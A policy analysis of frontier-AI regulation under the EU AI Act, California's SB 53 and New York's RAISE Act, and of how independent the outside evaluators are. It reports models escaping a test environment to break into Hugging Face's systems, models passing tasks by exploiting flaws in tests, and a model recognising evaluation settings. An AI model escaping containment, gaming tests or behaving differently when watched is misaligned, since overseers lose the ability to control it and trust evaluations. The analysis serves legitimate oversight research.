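The Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can carry out the AI Office's evaluations, and a majority of the panel can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model. A third of the members can support a request that a company provide information, although the AI Office may refuse to send it.

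The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from being employed by an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. It must also check for conflicts before a member's work on an evaluation overlaps with other tasks for the panel.

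An earlier draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that the final version requires only independence from providers. The earlier requirement might have excluded many of the people who know most about testing models, but the final one allows experts who are paid by a foundation that wants stricter rules, or who worked for an AI company until shortly before their appointment. Readers of the experts' declarations have to judge such ties for themselves.

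### Critics who find the Code too weak or too strict

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in 2025 that AI companies had privileged access to the drafting of the Code. The companies attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. Access alone doesn't prove influence, and the drafters had good reason to talk to those who would have to carry out the measures. Comparing each draft with the companies' written requests would provide stronger evidence.

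The changes between drafts give the critics some support. The number of commitments for systemic-risk models fell from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final version, but the drafters were also merging and simplifying the text. The complaint about fundamental rights is more substantial. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made assessing risks to rights and democracy largely voluntary. The final Code requires companies to consider such risks when they draw up their list, but only the four named risks are compulsory for every model. Those four include manipulation that undermines democratic processes but not, for example, discrimination.

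Other critics are more worried about enforcement. Before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, SaferAI and other groups urged it to use them early. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and included measures far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but anyone can check the claim about scope against the law. The claim has some basis for outside evaluation, because the Act's explanatory text mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, whereas the Code makes outside testing the normal requirement. Virkkunen told ECO that the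 Act itself requires outside testing for very capable models, but a company that has not signed could dispute that in court.

Signatories have complained as well. When xAI signed the safety chapter, it called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking the EU to suspend the Act's main duties for two years, and Mistral then signed the Code. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company thinks the measures are right, since it may have signed only for legal certainty.

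### Industry's share of the standards committee

The Code is meant to be used until Europe has formal technical standards for these models. Such standards would give companies more protection than the Code does. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers, so a regulator has to show that it does not.

JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards, belongs to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) found that 55% of its 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The companies included Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

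The group opposes corporate influence and had reason to publicise a high figure. The figure is also weak evidence of who wrote which clause, and national standards bodies vote on the final text. But it does show that regulated parties and their advisers make up a large part of the committee. JTC 21 has so far worked mainly on standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and not on general-purpose models. If it takes on the subject of the Code, it will have to define terms such as "state of the art" in more detail, and the scientific panel's independence rules will not apply to the committee's members.

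## California's SB 53: companies bound to standards they write themselves

California's Senate Bill 53 makes company safety frameworks more directly enforceable than the EU's Code of Practice does. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company decides what the framework contains.

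### What the law requires

The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is mainly about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

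A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only in-house. The company must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law sets no minimum for any of these, so a cautious framework and a lax one could both satisfy the duty to publish.

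Developers have several further duties:

- When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
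- A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, while EU fines can reach 3%.

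The new whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed this group. Other employees must rely on an older state law that protects people who report lawbreaking. SB 53 makes that law more useful, because a large developer that ignores its own safety framework is now breaking the law.

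### The evidence the legislature had

In the law's findings, the legislators cite hearing testimony and one document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). Newsom had commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Five of the law's sixteen findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word, so they add no support beyond the report itself. The legislators also made a significant cut to the report's sentence naming whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency. Their version omits third-party evaluations.

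Both supporters and opponents with a stake in the outcome influenced the bill. An analysis by the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, technology companies lobbied against parts of the bill and weakened it.

The report's 23 contributors came from Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The report gives affiliations "for identification purposes only" and contains no declaration of financial interests, although some contributors had relevant ones. Fei-Fei Li, one of the three leaders, had co-founded the AI company World Labs, and the reviewer Ion Stoica had co-founded Databricks, which sells AI software. Neither tie shows that a particular recommendation was biased,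 but readers who saw only the university affiliations could not take the ties into account. Bommasani and colleagues also received more than 60 comments on a draft, at least a quarter of them from industry. They summarised the comments without naming the senders, so readers generally cannot tell which changes companies asked for.

The Californian report is also not fully independent of other major AI policy documents. Four of its contributors had helped write the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which it builds on. Yoshua Bengio, who led that international report, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI both reviewed the Californian draft and helped lead the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones would be.

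Only six of the report's 145 references are system cards or model cards from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Including other work by companies, their staff and the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum brings the share to roughly one in nine. But Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on the six cards to argue that the danger had grown since the veto. For example, Anthropic had seen a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. They also cited a test on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. SecureBio, whose staff worked on much of the research on AI and biological weapons, helped develop that test.

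These sources are reasonable evidence that a hazard might exist, but not that publishing a framework reduces it.

### The case for transparency

The report bases its case for transparency partly on the history of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Tobacco companies campaigned to cast doubt on outside studies while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. In 1980 an engineer warned an oil-industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risk. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives. Some commenters replied that AI companies already publish far more about their risks than those industries did.

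The history of two industries known for deception shows that companies can hide what they know and that the harm can be enormous, though not how often this happens. That is enough to justify asking for disclosure, but it supports independent checks at least as strongly. Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency alone is insufficient", because companies can distort the public's understanding even when evidence is available. SB 53 lacks the third-party audits that SB 1047 had provided for. Wiener predicted that they could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

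The report also offers American pesticide regulation as a success story, without mentioning the dispute over glyphosate.

The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that AI companies disclose too little. The index gave 14 developers an average score of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, also led the index, and the index relies on reports that the developers submitted. Neither fact makes the low scores suspicious, since companies had an incentive to submit material that would raise them. But the index measures how much companies disclose, not whether disclosure makes anyone safer. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are "often difficult to measure".

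### The origin of the computing threshold

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor rescinded. Biden's order gave no data for the figure and treated it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could define better criteria. The figure therefore comes from the judgement of federal officials, not from an experiment. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under SB 53.

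The California Report gives the threshold only partial support. It describes training compute as fairly easy to measure and to estimate in advance, but a poor predictor of risk. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, and developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power when a model answers, which a count of training operations leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise governments not to use compute alone, and suggest it may work best as an easily applied first filter. They also advise against generic measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. Under SB 53, a company has to publish a framework only if it exceeds thresholds for both training compute and company size.

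A weakly supported threshold is less harmful here than it would be as a safety limit, because it determines only which companies have to publish and report. Setting it too high is a more serious mistake than setting it too low, because the state may hear nothing about a dangerous model, while a low threshold only makes some companies write unnecessary documents. The state may also have trouble finding out which companies are above the threshold, since often only the developer knows how much computing power it used.

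California has a process for correcting the number. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify whom the law covers, and it accepted public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

### Why the design might need little independent evidence

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that it requires much less evidence than a ban or a numerical limit would. The legislature did not have to prove that any particular safeguard works, because companies choose their own. A company also cannot easily complain that its own promise is impossible to keep. The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". As with the EU Code, this shows that the duty is feasible but not that it works.

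The ban on false statements could also make company reports more informative. In the earlier illustration, a favourable report from an interested source raised a regulator's confidence only from 50% to 60%. If fear of a penalty halved the chance that the source would call a dangerous product safe, the same report would raise confidence to 75%. The ban has this effect only if somebody can detect false statements, and SB 53 gives the state no general power to test models or demand the data behind a summary.

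Finally, the reports could supply evidence for better rules later, as Casper and colleagues recommend, but most of this evidence will stay confidential. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of in-house risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised annual figures on incidents and whistleblower reports. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

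Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. It approved of the bill relying on disclosure instead of detailed technical rules, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic had already published a framework, so complying would take relatively little extra work. Its support is therefore weak evidence that the duties improve safety.

### Promising little, or changing the promise

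The main objection to SB 53 is that it encourages vague commitments, because the Attorney General can enforce a precise promise more easily than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Even for existing frameworks, it "remains legally unclear" what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company can also change its framework without the state's approval, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

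In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned from the company's own account of the revision what had changed and in which direction. The table shows five revisions published since SB 53 took effect. It leaves out one by the South Korean company Naver, whose earlier framework is public only as an English summary.

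| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

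Anthropic's revision is the clearest test of the objection. The company explained at length why it had loosened commitments it had made regardless of what its competitors did. But in that explanation it did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes. It never mentioned, for example, that it had removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. The general explanation may still be enough for SB 53, which requires a company to justify a modification but not to list the changes.

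It is also unclear how much of that framework the law makes binding. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, parts of which repeat SB 53 almost word for word. If the law binds Anthropic only to that document, the company can loosen its better-known policy without changing its legal duties. Anthropic has published a list of changes to the compliance document but withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the list.

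xAI's revision raises a more direct question about compliance. Zhu found 44 material changes and no published account of them. If xAI meets the law's revenue test and these changes amount to a "material modification", a term that SB 53 does not define, the company owed the public a justification. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

Across all twelve revisions, before and after the law took effect, companies weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. There were exceptions: Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened, and most of Meta's changes were additions. Weaker wording also does not always mean weaker safety, since a company may drop a promise that served no purpose. But companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. They did not clearly identify 60% of changes in three revisions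 before 2026 and 67% in five since. That is too few revisions to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign in them that the duty to justify changes has made companies' accounts more complete.

Zhu coded the changes with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, and no second person checked the coding independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they largely agreed on which changes were material and which way they went. They agreed much less on whether companies had announced them. The figures on weakening are therefore more reliable than those on disclosure. (Zhu's results hardly flatter Anthropic, so there is little reason to suspect that its models favoured the company.)

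The state has not yet produced its own evidence. Its first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from January 2027, and the Attorney General has apparently not yet sued anyone under the law.

### A hack outside the reporting rules

SB 53 did not cover the most prominent AI incident of its first year, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considers this a mistake. The incident fell outside the law partly because most categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The public learned of the break-in because the two companies chose to disclose it.

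In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request is more credible than OpenAI's earlier opposition because the new duty would burden OpenAI. But OpenAI made the request after the hack became public, and its competitors would have the same duty.

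In September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote similar laws in New York and Illinois went further and called on the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). By then, Illinois had passed a law that requires outside safety auditors.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its final text as nearly identical to SB 53's but stricter in places. Repeated violations can cost a company up to $3 million, compared with up to $1 million in California. The RAISE Act shows that a second state found this approach acceptable, but it adds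 almost no evidence that the approach works, because New York adopted it before SB 53 had taken effect and had no results from California to learn from.

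## Outside evaluators who depend on AI companies for money and access

California's SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to check its safety claims. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but few people have the skills to do them, and many of them work for a few dozen small organisations. These evaluators need a company's permission to test a model before release, and often need the company's approval to publish what they find.

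### What evaluators do and what they need

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the non-profit in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR gives models long tasks in areas such as software development to see how much they can do without human help. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, looks for signs that a model would secretly work against its developer.

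Evaluators also review reports that companies write about themselves. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions. Another Anthropic report relied substantially on internal tests and a survey that the company only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR had seen some of this evidence but had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Because the company has already chosen the evidence, reviews like these are closer to a second opinion than to a new experiment.

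In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has acknowledged that this free use, along with its access to unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

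Other evaluators take fees. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct form of influence, but an evaluator may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

Company money can also arrive indirectly. SaferAI scores companies on safety, and its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article with no named author and some inconsistent figures. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered Anthropic's score three times, so the tie has not prevented criticism. Evaluators' staff may also have a financial stake. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments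 of General-Purpose AI* that people who leave an AI company for an evaluator often cannot sell their shares straight away.

Personal ties are common in this small field. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close relationships with people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will almost inevitably have crossed.

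Time may matter as much as money. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to assess its model Astra, and SecureBio says it got four, after already narrowing the scope of its assessment. Tests can also be expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that he would need to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test properly whether a model can exploit them.

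### FrontierMath

Late disclosure can damage confidence in a test even if nobody has tampered with it. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. It disclosed OpenAI's funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know of OpenAI's involvement.

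Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the group should have been more open. He said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI was also preparing a set of problems that OpenAI could not see. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This score does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. But readers in December had no way to allow for OpenAI's access to the problems, and they could do little to check whether it had kept a verbal promise.

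### The Hugging Face investigation

Evaluators took on a more important job after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, investigate how its models had escaped their test environment. METR took no payment for this.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

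OpenAI then redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they also worried companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. The admission is credible because it hurts the evaluators' reputation for independence. It also shows that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company even when that company doesn't pay it.

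The report still alarmed many people inside and outside the industry, and within weeks it had prompted the leading companies to promise outsiders much more access.

### Pledges, an accord and three dismissals

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access" as well. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products to other companies. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

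At the end of September, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by executives of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could keep its promise with a narrow review by an evaluator it chose.

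At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Greenblatt. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

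Balesni and Korbak believe they lost their jobs because of their contact with evaluators. They say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI replies that it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason. Wang's case seems different. She says she was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, which she describes as a mistake that she reported at once.

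OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation, so it is not publicly known whether the company had good grounds for the dismissal. Even a justified dismissal could make other employees afraid to speak to evaluators, and Balesni and Korbak say former colleagues have told them this has happened. Balesni and Korbak have an interest in this account, but their proposal to write down how staff may communicate with auditors is sensible.

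### Who controls publication

A company that can block publication can reveal only its good results. In the earlier illustration, this kind of selection made a good source almost as weak as a bad one. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 gave it this power by treating an evaluator's own results from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information and requiring its written approval before publication. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy.

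Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators editorial independence in September 2026. But two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October the companies were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

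Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator could carry one company's secrets to another. One remedy under discussion was to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it could make a small evaluator more dependent on a single company.

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to those its own risk assessors use. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, at the lowest, does narrower reviews and still needs permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although those examiners work for the state and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

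OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms it agreed with Apollo differ noticeably from those Anthropic gave METR:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
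| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

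Several researchers said OpenAI had broken its promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

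Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi welcomes the four evaluators OpenAI chose but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. California law now requires OpenAI to follow those policies, so a regulator would particularly want to know whether it does.

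METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected an effect this large, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the result. However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so the public now has to trust METR about those findings instead of Anthropic.

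### Conditions for independence

Brundage and colleagues set out what an auditor would need to be independent. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They think auditors should be able to examine the inside of the model, its training and records of decisions, and to interview staff, with more access for audits meant to provide more confidence. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

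Their plan handles secrecy by producing two versions of a report. The public would see a summary or a redacted text, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would read the full report. A regulator with the full report could check whether the redactions hid anything important, which readers of METR's work on Anthropic cannot do.

AEF-1 is less ambitious. It sets minimum operating conditions and asks evaluators to answer questions about how they did the work and what conflicts of interest they had. Several organisations have adopted it, and it has made some problems visible. For example, outsiders know that SecureBio had four days to test Astra because SecureBio disclosed this under the standard. But AEF-1 binds only evaluators that choose to use it, and it cannot make a company grant the 16 days that SecureBio was missing.

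Waiting periods could be the hardest condition to apply. A rule that kept former AI company staff out of evaluation for two years would exclude many of the people who best understand the systems, and METR already has trouble hiring enough researchers. A regulator might instead bar people only from assessing their former employer, and require them to sell any shares in it before they begin evaluation work.

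### What happens when the auditor's client stops choosing

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI companies do with their outside evaluators. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

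The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system, which assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

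This is stronger evidence than a comparison of paid and unpaid AI evaluators would be, because factories were randomly assigned to a system. But the experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee, the checks and the incentives at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. It also relied on inspectors being able to take readings from the same chimney and find out whether the auditor had told the truth. AI regulators mostly lack such a check, and two honest evaluators can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

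Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar pool for AI. Companies would pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which they estimated in 2025 would come to $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. They suggest that the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money, with an independent non-profit in charge. The non-profit would have to control the choice of assessors in practice, or the companies would choose them collectively.

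METR's difficulty during the Hugging Face investigation was that OpenAI controlled access to the evidence. A funding pool would not have helped, because METR already worked without a fee.

### Independent verification organisations

A newer proposal, the independent verification organisation (IVO), is meant to address the problems of both money and access. An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. In the version the policy group Fathom proposed in 2025, governments would license the organisations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) develop the design in more detail in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

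In the version proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, companies pay for verification but do not choose who does it. A separate oversight body decides which organisations qualify and checks that they still do. Lawmakers decide which systems need verification, so that evaluators cannot create work for themselves or impose their own view of which risks matter. The proposal would also cover everyday uses as well as catastrophic risks. The same model might need verification when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails.

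Each finding would apply only to a particular version of a system, used for stated purposes under stated conditions, and would need another review after an update. An evaluator could also conclude that the evidence was insufficient. Without that option, an evaluator may pass a system after four days of testing merely because it found nothing wrong.

Legislators are ahead of the research. California passed two laws in September 2026. One lets organisations apply for official status as an independent verification organisation (IVO), and the other requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or an auditor. Connecticut has a pilot programme with up to five organisations. In Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months.

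Some of the support for this approach comes from people who would benefit from it. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, but Fathom, which helped draft the federal bill, produced the survey. A Quinnipiac University poll, in which 86% favoured mandatory independent safety standards, is better evidence of demand for outside checks in general. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they too have an interest in a larger market. These interests don't count against separating who pays an evaluator from who chooses it, which the Gujarat results support, though there are no comparable results for AI yet.

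### What an outside evaluation can support in a rule

Even a fully independent evaluator has to use today's tests, which can overstate or understate a model's abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

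Other tests probably understate what a model can do. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, performance improved by up to 59% when testers let models use ten times as much text, and it was still rising at the highest limit. Models may also behave differently when they recognise signs of a test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised the test. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if it saw no signs of a test.

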